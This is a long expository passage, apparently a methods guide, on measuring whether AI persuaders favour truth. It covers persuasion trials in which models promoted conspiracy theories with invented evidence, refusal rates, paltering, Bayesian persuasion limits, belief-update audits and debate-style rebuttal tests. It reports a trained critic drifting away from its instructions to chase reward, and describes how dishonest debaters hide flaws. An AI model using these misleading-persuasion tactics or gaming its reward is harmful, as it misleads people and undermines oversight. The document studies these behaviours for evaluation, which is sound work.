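In Study 1, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The average effect of promotion was 1.5 points larger on the 100-point scale (95% CI -1.0 to 4.0), so any average advantage for truth was probably no more than a point. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. In both studies, the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to.

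In Study 1, the average effects of debunking and promotion were almost equal, but debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. If "convinced" means a shift of at least 40 points, the likelihood ratio is 2.3. Costello and colleagues noticed this difference only after the fact, but they found the same pattern in Study 4. A tester should decide before the trial what counts as being convinced, because the choice can determine the result.

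Participants preferred the AI that misled them. In Study 1, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Study 2 produced similar ratings. A pooled comparison in the paper favors the debunking AI, but this conflicts with the figures for the individual studies and with the abstract. The participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI may have seemed adversarial because it contradicted them. A judge's opinion of an argument can't replace testing the same persuader on the other side.

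The trials have two limits. First, they used conspiracy theories to represent falsehoods. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for the truth nearly always meant arguing against a dramatic claim. If dramatic claims are easier to argue for, that could have hidden an advantage for truth. Including some real conspiracies, such as Watergate, would separate the effect of truth from the effect of drama. Second, the participants were undecided by design, so the trials provide little evidence about people who already have a firm opinion.

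### When the persuader supplies the truth advantage

In Study 3, instructing the persuader to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by more than half but left debunking about as effective as before, which produced a truth advantage of 6.4 points. This advantage came from the change in the persuader, and nothing suggests that the participants had become better at spotting falsehoods.

Part of the change came from the model not trying to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in the conversations where it didn't try, and must have risen by between 7 and 8 points in the rest, still well below the 11.9 of Study 2. When Costello and colleagues left out the conversations where it didn't try, the truth advantage fell to 3.1 points, which was barely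 significant. So roughly half of the advantage came from the model's failure to argue the false side, and the rest from weaker arguments when it did. Study 3 was exploratory, but it repeated Study 2's design and changed only the instructions.

Study 4 shows that a trial can mislead if nobody checks whether the persuader tried. It tested four models that were then among the most advanced, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. But when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, belief fell by 14.0 points. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of these conversations and argued against it in 62.5%, so the drop doesn't show that people see through its false arguments.

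Whether to count refusals depends on how the tester describes the persuader's method. Someone deciding whether to let the public use GPT-5.2 should count them, since they are part of how it behaves, but someone testing whether people can recognise a false argument should leave them out, because those conversations contain none. A persuader may also hold back when arguing the false side without openly refusing, which is harder to detect.

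Leaving out refusals can bias the comparison. A model may refuse to defend only the most absurd theories, so that the remaining false claims are more plausible than the claims on the true side. For the first three studies, Costello and colleagues therefore also estimated how the model would have responded to the opposite instruction. They then compared the conversations where it promoted a theory with the debunking conversations where, by their estimate, it would have agreed to promote one.

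A persuader may also give up because the judge argues well. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches full size on day 10 was half that size on day 5. The right answer is day 9, and the model conceded in 54% of these conversations. Excluding such cases removes some of the judges' best arguments from the results. Costello and colleagues reduced this problem by assessing compliance from the model's first substantive message, before the participant had much chance to reply.

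### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories under the accuracy instruction. Costello and colleagues used an AI fact-checker with web access to rate the model's claims. The share of false claims it made when promoting a theory fell from 22.8% in Study 2 to 5.9% in Study 3. Yet even in the quarter of promotional conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points across the first three studies.

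Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. For example, a persuader could point out that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, and leave out that good copies of the broadcast survive. A fact-checker who checks one sentence at a time would find nothing wrong. The debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model could mislead even an ideal judge this way.

A both-sides trial records every false claim a judge accepts, whatever persuaded them, so it counts judges who were misled by true statements (paltering). A fact-check would miss these judges, and someone reading the transcripts for misleading statements might miss them too. When Jones and colleagues had two people look for such statements independently, the two agreed less often than on any other feature of the conversations.

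A trial that allows lying also gives little evidence of how well a persuader could mislead people using only true statements. Jones and colleagues' persuaders were free to lie, and only 1.4% of the conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. If a developer plans to forbid a model to lie, the trial should forbid it too.

### What the judges already know

Costello and colleagues' results seem to conflict with experiments where truth had a clear advantage. A possible explanation from Jones and colleagues is that the advantage depends on the judges' confidence. They combined 677 conversations in which an AI argued against the judge's first answer and judges could not tell from the AI's record which side was true. The AI succeeded 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

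The judges had rated their confidence from 0 to 100. At a confidence of 50, the fitted success rates were 83% for true answers and 82% for false ones. At 90, they were 77% and 60%, which raises the likelihood ratio from about 1.01 to 1.28. Most of the difference came from judges who were confident and right, because they became much harder to persuade. Even at a confidence of 90 or more, 45% of the judges' answers were wrong, but those who were right may have had some knowledge that helped them resist a false argument.

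This fits the near-equal results in Costello and colleagues' first two studies, where everyone began undecided. It also makes the truth advantage harder to rely on, because people usually consult an expert about things they are unsure of. But the analysis was exploratory, and the two research teams used very different questions.

The argument itself also seems to matter. In one experiment, some judges saw only a message from the AI claiming that one answer was correct. Without feedback, they switched to true answers 25% of the time and to false ones 32%. When the AI could discuss the question, the figures were 81% and 48%. Each AI always took the same side in these trials, so its record could have influenced the judges. But the record was the same with the bare messages, where true answers had no advantage, so something in the conversation helped judges tell the answers apart.

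In a later experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The human truth advantage was larger, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.0 compared with 1.2 for GPT-5, but the difference between the two advantages wasn't statistically significant. People succeeded only 26% of the time when they had to defend a false answer after choosing the right one themselves, perhaps because they find it hard to argue for something they don't believe. If so, part of the truth advantage in ordinary human argument comes from the persuader's difficulty with lying, which an AI persuader may not share.

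### How many judges are enough

Suppose a tester expects judges to accept 70% of true answers and 50% of false ones. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding the expected difference if it exists. With acceptance rates *a* and *b*, and *m* as their average, the number of judges needed on each side is

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)²

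The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Here *m* is 0.6, and the formula gives 3.72 / 0.04, or 93 judges per side. Detecting a smaller difference would take far more judges.

| Accept if true | Accept if false | Judges per side |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 93 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,565 |

The formula assumes that each judge gives one verdict. If every judge hears arguments for both true and false answers, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz, the tester can compare each judge's verdicts in the two cases and may need fewer people. But extra judges can't make up for too few questions, because even a thousand verdicts on the billiard ball question would only show how persuasive the AI is on that topic.

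A trial large enough to detect a difference may still measure it imprecisely. If each side has 93 judges, and 70% are convinced on the true side and 50% on the false side, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 1.8. Over that range, being convinced would raise a 50% probability that a claim is true to between 52% and 64%.

Failing to find a significant difference can be even less informative. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the AI succeeded 82% of the time with false answers and 76% with true ones, a difference that wasn't significant. With about 60 judges on each side, these figures are compatible with anything from a 20-point advantage for falsehood to a 9-point advantage for truth. Costello and colleagues' first study also found no significant difference, but its much narrower confidence interval supports the conclusion that the two sides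 were nearly equal.

### The ethics of misleading participants

A both-sides trial deliberately exposes people to persuasive falsehoods, and a better persuader misleads more of them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue that researchers cannot justify causing participants real harm. In their trials of a Google model, with 10,101 people in three countries, they measured small changes in belief and behavior as a sign of what might happen when more is at stake. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts to avoid spreading conspiracy theories online.

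Participants should know before they agree to take part that they may hear false information. The drawback is that people who expect to be misled may be more careful than they would be in ordinary life. Jones and colleagues told judges that the advisor might be wrong, and revealed only afterwards that it had been instructed to argue for particular answers.

The correction afterwards should address what each participant heard. Danry and colleagues told participants only that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive, while Jones and colleagues gave them a list of the correct answers. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. Costello and colleagues first told participants that the AI might have used false or invented information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and rebutted its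 false claims one by one.

In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In Study 2, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. Participants received the notice and the rebuttal together, so the results don't show which one lowered belief. They gave their final rating immediately, so the results also don't show whether the effect lasted. In Study 1, promoting one conspiracy theory had also raised belief in others, but the final rating covered only the theory discussed.

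A tester can also expose fewer people to falsehoods by assigning twice as many judges to the true side as to the false side. The 70% and 50% example then needs 138 judges on the true side and 69 on the false side, instead of 93 on each. This means 24 fewer people hear a false argument, but the tester has to recruit 21 more people in total.

### Using AI judges instead

Using AI judges would cost much less and avoid misleading anyone, but the trial would then measure how often the persuader convinces AI models rather than people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so tests with simulated users are only as good as the simulation. For example, the weaker AI models in Carro and colleagues' study did not benefit from debate as people did.

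Running one model 93 times also doesn't provide 93 independent judges, because all the copies share weaknesses. The tester chooses questions whose answers people don't know, but a model may already know them. The tester could withhold the relevant information from the model, as in the experiments with hidden stories, but would still need human judges to find out whether people respond as the model does.

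AI is more useful for checking whether the persuader tried. The results of Costello and colleagues' automated check matched human readers' judgments 84% of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each other. But reading transcripts can't show whether the argument worked. In Akbulut and colleagues' trials, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior.

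## Checking how far truthful evidence could have moved belief

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even when its instructions required accurate arguments. To interpret a result like that, a tester needs to know how far true statements alone could move a judge who reasons well. Economists have worked out the limit for an ideal case, in which the persuader cannot lie and the judge weighs the evidence correctly. Even then, the persuader can get the judge to accept many false claims.

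### The prosecutor's investigation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A courtroom judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and so convicts if guilt is at least 50% probable. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows how the prosecutor investigated, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

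Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30. But the prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation:

1. It gives an incriminating result for all 30 guilty defendants.
2. It also gives an incriminating result for 3/7 of the innocent defendants, which is another 30 people.
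3. It clears the other 40 innocent defendants.
4. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows that half the people who get one are guilty, so the probability of guilt rises from 30% to 50%.
5. The judge convicts all 60. (At exactly 50% the judge could go either way, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that ties favor the prosecutor.)

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet convicts 60% of them. Nobody lies and the judge reasons correctly, but 43% of innocent defendants are still convicted, so truthfulness and rationality do not guarantee sound verdicts. An incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of only 7/3, or about 2.3, which is just enough to reach the judge's threshold for conviction. The evidence also does not make the judge more accurate. The verdict is right for 70 defendants out of 100, the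 same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

No other investigation would get more convictions. If an investigation cleared some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could change it to incriminate them too, which would also make an incriminating result more credible. If an incriminating result left the judge more than 50% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people and the judge would still convict.

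### The limit on truthful persuasion

The prosecutor changed how often the judge convicts, but not the judge's average belief. The judge ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0% sure in 40, which averages to the original 30%. This holds for any honest evidence and any rational judge. If the prior is *μ*₀, and the evidence leads to each posterior *μ* with probability *τ*(*μ*), then

Σ *τ*(*μ*) *μ* = *μ*₀

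Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction. Some honest investigation can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior.

The persuader's best strategy follows from this. Write *v*(*μ*) for the persuader's expected payoff when the judge's belief is *μ*. The most the persuader can expect is

*V*(*μ*₀) = max Σ *τ*(*μ*) *v*(*μ*), where the posteriors average to *μ*₀

On a graph, *V*, the concave closure of *v*, looks like a string pulled tight over the curve of *v*. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief is below 50% and 1 otherwise, so the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at 50%, then stays flat. At a belief of 30%, its height is 0.6, which is the conviction rate. The persuader can gain from choosing the evidence only if the string is above the curve at the prior.

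If the prosecutor's payoff were the judge's stated probability of guilt, the graph would be a straight line, and no choice of honest evidence would raise the average payoff. The prosecutor gains because the judge turns a probability into a yes-or-no verdict. Asking judges for probabilities as well as verdicts therefore helps a tester see whether a persuader is winning many verdicts with probabilities barely above the threshold.

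The averaging rule also limits how often honest evidence can make a rational judge confident of something false. Suppose a fraction *p* of claims are true, and the judge becomes at least *t* sure of some of them. At least a fraction *t* of those must be true, and the group can't contain more true claims than exist. So the share of false claims of which the judge becomes this sure is at most

*p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*)

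| Claims that are true | False claims reaching 50% belief, at most | Reaching 75% | Reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 43% | 14% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% | 11% |

In a both-sides trial, half the assigned answers are false. If judges who know this end up 90% sure of a quarter of the false answers, that exceeds the limit for rational judges given honest evidence. Unless the result is due to chance in a small sample, either the persuader lied or the judges misread the evidence, perhaps by not allowing for how the persuader selected it. A result under the limit doesn't show that the persuader was honest, since lies may also have small effects.

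Real judges can be easier to mislead than the ideal one. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use a standard formula for such errors, which raises the two parts of Bayes' rule to different powers:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^*α* × (likelihood ratio)^*β*

A rational judge has *α* = *β* = 1, and a judge who neglects the base rate has an *α* below 1. If the courtroom judge has an *α* of 0.5, the prosecutor can use an investigation that incriminates 65% of the innocent, and the judge will convict 76% of all defendants, even though the evidence is as truthful as before.

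### Auditing a judge's changes of mind

An auditor can also use the averaging rule, which statisticians call the martingale property, to check a judge without knowing the right answers. A rational judge's current belief equals the expected value of their next belief, given everything they believe now. If the judge could predict becoming more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today. One change of mind proves nothing, but across many cases an auditor shouldn't be able to predict which way the judge's beliefs will move.

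The simplest audit checks whether the average change in belief is close to zero. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposes a test that also considers how much beliefs fluctuate. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is *π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the current belief, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational judge, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes certain with hardly any movement is probably making a different error.

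In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and wants to know if both will be heads. The initial belief is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, and the total movement is 5/16. If the first toss is tails, belief drops to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should.

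To run the test, the auditor collects *n* changes of belief, subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement for each, and computes

*Z* = √*n* × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)

A value beyond about ±2 is evidence against rational updating. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only if total movement is at least 3, because the approximation behind it can fail for large numbers of tiny changes. Reaching 3 would take 75 changes of 20 points each, so a single case is rarely enough. They also prove that, for a judge who starts at 50%, rational updating produces total movement above about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, but passing that threshold would take 52 changes of 20 points.

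Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Careless reporting also adds movement, but only very careless reporting could add this much. In a simulation where reports of a 50% belief mostly ranged from 40% to 60%, the excess was only 8%. Prices on a large sports betting market passed the test, on average, after the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

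The courtroom judge also passes the audit. The judge's belief moves from 30% to 50% in 60% of cases and to 0% in the rest, so average movement is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. Uncertainty falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.15, also a drop of 0.06. The audit finds no error because the judge reasoned correctly. Since it can only detect bad reasoning, it misses a persuader who exploits good reasoning.

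### Testing language models for drift

AI judges make this kind of audit cheap, since a tester can record their beliefs at every step. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, checked whether language models talk themselves into whatever they first thought. They fitted a straight line to the models' changes in belief:

change in belief = *β*₁ × starting belief + *β*₀ + error

The Martingale Score, the estimate of *β*₁, should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that, compared with the average change, high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

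They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, contested opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were told to think critically, told to stick to their first view, or given no special instructions. GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the model believed the answer. Its estimates mostly agreed with those of two people who rated a small sample (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72).

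With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions had positive scores. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. If the rate stayed the same for five steps, two contested opinions that began 20 points apart would end up about 33 points apart, and two forecasts would end up 24 points apart.

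Telling the models to think critically made little difference. The average score was 0.072, compared with 0.075 when they had no instructions and 0.082 when they were told to stick to their first view. Debate had a clearer effect on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. But it didn't prevent entrenchment on paper decisions, where every score was positive and many were significant.

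Models with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts, so the score may be useful where nobody knows the answers. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the same link for paper decisions. A positive score also doesn't show which belief is wrong, since a model that starts out too hesitant and then reaches the right level of confidence will also score above zero.

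Cheng and colleagues' results are more favorable to AI judges. They divided trial records from London's Old Bailey into pieces of evidence and had models act as the court, with the most incriminating evidence presented either first or last. The larger models came fairly close to rational updating without being told how, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect. Smaller models were less reliable. All of these models were responding to new evidence, whereas the models He and colleagues tested had only their own reasoning to update on.

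### What the averages hide

A persuader can control beliefs completely and still pass an audit of the average change. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The researchers assigned people to the two sides in equal numbers, so the average change over everyone was

(13.6 − 12.1) / 2 ≈ 0.75 points

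Beliefs moved in whichever direction the AI argued, but an auditor who had the ratings and didn't know which side the AI was on would see almost no drift.

The audit can make a better persuader look worse. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, beliefs changed by +4.6 and −11.0 points, an average drift of −3.2. This drift is larger because GPT-4o was better at promoting the truth, and nearly all the theories were false.

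The solution is to audit each side separately. If judges know that a coin toss decided the persuader's side, the side is no evidence, and a rational judge's average belief should not change in either group. Costello and colleagues' participants didn't know about the random assignment. Someone who assumed the AI was giving its honest opinion might reasonably have moved toward that opinion, so the shifts don't prove that each participant reasoned badly.

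The other two audits also have limitations. The Martingale Score does not detect a shift that is the same for everyone. If a persuader raises every judge's belief by 20 points, *β*₀ absorbs the whole change and the score is zero.

Augenblick and Rabin's test cannot detect errors in a move that starts from 50%. Suppose a persuader moves every judge's belief from 50% to 90%. Movement is 0.4², or 0.16, and uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. The judges pass, although all of them moved 40 points in the same direction. This matters for persuasion trials because testers often look for undecided people. In Costello and colleagues' first study, the average starting belief was 55.

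A tester who knows the answers can remove this blind spot by adding each answer as the last step in its record. Suppose half the claims in the example are true. Belief then moves from 90% to 100% for the true claims and from 90% to 0% for the false ones, which adds an average movement of 0.41. The total is 0.57, more than twice the 0.25 that rational updating allows.

### When the assumptions fail

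The limit on truthful persuasion depends on conditions that rarely hold outside a model. One is commitment, meaning the persuader must choose the investigation openly and report whatever it finds. A drug company can violate this condition by running several trials and publishing only the best one.

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a persuader who runs experiments in private and shows only some of the results. The persuader can't falsify results, and the judge doesn't know how many experiments the persuader ran. Arieli and Stewart prove that such a persuader can often do exactly as well as one with full commitment. This holds if the persuader can always run at least one experiment and the judge can respond to suspicious disclosures in a way that the persuader would like no better than the usual outcomes.

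In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer buys if at least 75% sure it is good. The number of tests the seller can run follows a geometric distribution with a mean of two. A good product always passes a test, and a bad one passes 20% of the time. The seller runs as many tests as possible and shows the customer one pass, if there is one. A customer who takes the pass at face value is 83% sure the product is good. But a bad product has a one in three chance of passing at least once, so a customer who allows for the hidden tests is only 75% sure. That is just enough to buy, so one in three bad products sells.

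A customer who doesn't suspect hidden tests is easier to exploit. The seller could switch to a weaker test that a bad product passes a third of the time. A single pass would still seem to justify 75% confidence, but half the bad products would sell. A tester applying the limit should therefore find out what evidence the persuader had and left out.

AI persuaders don't normally commit to anything either. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used a framework based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's to train small models to persuade other models. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model was about as persuasive as much larger ones. The framework treats persuasion as choosing what to reveal, without deception. But the persuader was given the true state before writing its message. Its reward depended on the other model's final position, with no penalty for false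 statements, so it was free to lie and the theory's limit doesn't apply to it.

A second assumption is that the persuader and the judge share a prior. The audits also assume that this prior matches how often such claims are true. That was not so for Costello and colleagues' participants, who were at first undecided about theories that were nearly all false. When a judge's prior is that far off, good evidence should produce a predictable drift toward the truth, and an auditor who treats all drift as a fault will penalise it.

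The judge must also know all the possibilities in advance. Suppose the prosecutor's evidence points to an accomplice whom the judge had never considered. The judge never assigned that possibility a probability, so the later beliefs have no earlier value to average to.

### Persuasion by interpretation

A persuader can also leave the evidence alone and change what the judge thinks it means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. At first the investor assumes that the chance of success is the same for every company, and that every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the record was known. This gives a prediction of (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%.

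The entrepreneur says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. The prediction becomes (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. The investor already knew all the facts, but the new story seems to explain them better. Under that story, this exact record had a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the investor's original assumption. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever interpretation makes the known facts most probable, so this investor believes the entrepreneur, even if the original assumption was true.

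A good fit is weak evidence here because the persuader chose the story after seeing the facts. Their business example is the bestseller *Good to Great* (2001), in which Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. When the book came out, the theory that these companies had changed for the better explained their returns eight times as well as the theory that they had been lucky. After nearly 20 more years of slightly below-average returns, the theory that they had improved explained their returns less well than luck did.

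There is still a limit to what a persuader can achieve this way. A new interpretation must fit the facts at least as well as the judge's own, and a story in which the facts point strongly to something rare makes those facts improbable. The judge's belief in any possibility therefore can't rise above

prior probability of that possibility / probability of the facts under the judge's own interpretation

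Suppose 20% of investment funds are good. A client called Pat thinks that good funds have high returns in 75% of years and bad funds in 25%, which makes high returns 35% likely overall. After a year of high returns, Pat should think the fund is 43% likely to be good. A broker can raise this to 20/35, or 57%, by claiming that good funds always have high returns and bad ones sometimes do. The broker can't persuade Pat that only good funds have high returns, because that would make high returns just 20% likely, and Pat's own view would fit the high returns better.

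But this limit is much looser than the averaging rule. After a year of low returns, which Pat thinks is 65% likely, the broker can claim that good funds always start slowly. This raises Pat's belief that the fund is good from 8% to 20/65, or 31%. If Pat's own view is correct, Pat's average belief over many funds is 0.35 × 57% + 0.65 × 31%, or 40%, which is twice the share of funds that are good. No selection of honest evidence could have raised a rational client's average belief that far.

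An audit of Pat's beliefs would catch this broker, who always pushes them upwards. A tester can also catch the broker by asking what the opposite result would have meant. The broker's two stories contradict each other, since good funds can't always have high returns and always have low ones. To get both stories, the tester could give the same persuader a copy of the record with the results reversed, or make it say in advance what each possible result would show.

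The persuader has to commit to specific predictions, though. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a rule against contradicting earlier statements does not constrain the persuader by itself. The persuader can dismiss the results so far as inevitable and uninformative until the judge is ready to decide, and then give whichever interpretation is most useful.

Adding an opponent doesn't solve the problem either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam return to the courtroom, this time with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer interpreting the same evidence for a juror who will consider any story. Each lawyer can beat a story that moves the juror away from the prior with one that fits the evidence better and moves the juror less, so the juror reaches the same verdict as with no evidence. A belief that never moves passes every audit based on the averaging rule because it shows no drift, even though the juror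 has learned nothing from the evidence.

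## Testing whether an argument survives rebuttal

In a rebuttal test, a critic looks for mistakes in an argument that has already convinced a judge. These should be mistakes the judge can check, such as a quotation that isn't on the cited page, because hearing two sides only reinterpret the evidence may leave the judge no wiser. The argument survives if the judge still accepts its conclusion after hearing the criticism and the persuader's reply.

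### Setting up the test

The tester has to:

1. Choose a critic who is good at finding errors in this kind of argument and has no stake in its success.
2. Set the critic's budget, including how long it can search, what it can look up and how much it can say.
3. Reward the critic for finding flaws.
4. Let the persuader reply to the objections.
5. Decide in advance when to stop, for example after a fixed number of replies.
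6. Ask the judge for a verdict and a probability.

Kenton and colleagues at first set no word limit for the AI critic they trained. Its critiques grew longer, and it soon won almost every time because the judge favored long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

A critic's reward can override its instructions. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it whenever the judge rejected a solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. A tester who wants honest criticism should therefore reward objections that hold up when someone checks them, whether or not they sway the judge.

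The persuader needs rules too. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates with human debaters and human judges. Some dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers made all debaters state separate claims that an opponent could attack one at a time. Others made true claims with a misleading overall implication, so the rules also let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. To stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the time of the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't tailor its answer.

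Surviving rebuttal shows only that this critic, with the resources it had, found no flaw that the judge recognised. The critic may have missed a flaw, or found one and explained it badly. A judge who accepts an objection may still be right to keep the conclusion, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The tester should therefore say whether the judge is assessing the argument or its conclusion.

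### How much survival is worth

Suppose that 30 of 100 arguments have a fatal flaw, and that a critic persuades the judge to reject 60% of the flawed arguments and 10% of the sound ones. That leaves 12 flawed arguments and 63 sound ones. An argument that survives the critic therefore has a 12/75, or 16%, chance of having a fatal flaw, down from 30%.

In general, write *f* for the chance of a fatal flaw before the test, *d* for the chance that the critic sinks a flawed argument and *s* for the chance that it sinks a sound one. Then

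P(flaw | survives) = *f*(1 − *d*) / (*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*))

If 30 of 100 arguments are flawed, and the persuader hides the flaws so well that the critic rejects only 10% of the flawed arguments and 10% of the sound ones, then 27 flawed and 63 sound arguments survive. The chance that a surviving argument is flawed is still 30%, so survival is no evidence that an argument is sound.

| Flawed arguments sunk | Sound arguments sunk | Chance of a flaw if the argument survives | Chance of a flaw if the critic sinks it |
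|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| 60% | 10% | 16% | 72% |
| 60% | 50% | 26% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 50% | 38% | 20% |

The critic in the last row sinks sound arguments more often than flawed ones, so survival is a reason to suspect a flaw.

A tester can estimate both rates by giving the critic sound arguments and copies of them with planted errors. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a persuader hides, which would make the estimate of *d* too high.

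Adding critics helps only if they miss different flaws. If a second critic has the same rates as the one in the example and its successes are independent of the first's, an argument that survives both has an 8% chance of being flawed. But the first critic may have a 60% success rate because it catches every flaw of some kinds and none of others. A second copy of the same model would then miss the same flaws, and the chance would stay at 16%.

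### Flaws that neither side can find

A persuader can make *d* very low without knowing where its own argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater runs a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, though the test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says it is prime, picks some number *X*, and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it.

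At least one of those claims is false, but no publicly known method can find the factors of such a number in a reasonable time, so the honest debater can only answer that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides each range into smaller ones, and almost any range the judge checks will contain no factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof that the quick test works must be wrong, without naming the step.

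Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a critic can check ten of them at random. If one step contains a fatal error, the critic has a 1% chance of finding it. If we initially put the chance of such an error at 30%, the argument's survival should lower our estimate only to 29.8%, even if the critic never rejects a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, while an error in a short proof should be easy to find, so the judge could learn that *d* is low for one argument and high for the other. But they also had people debate physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, and found no way to tell the two kinds of argument apart in those debates. Honest arguments were long as well. Two of them had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in, and the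 judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several false but plausible subclaims to reason from and doesn't know which ones are false.

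The result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### Making the persuader find the error

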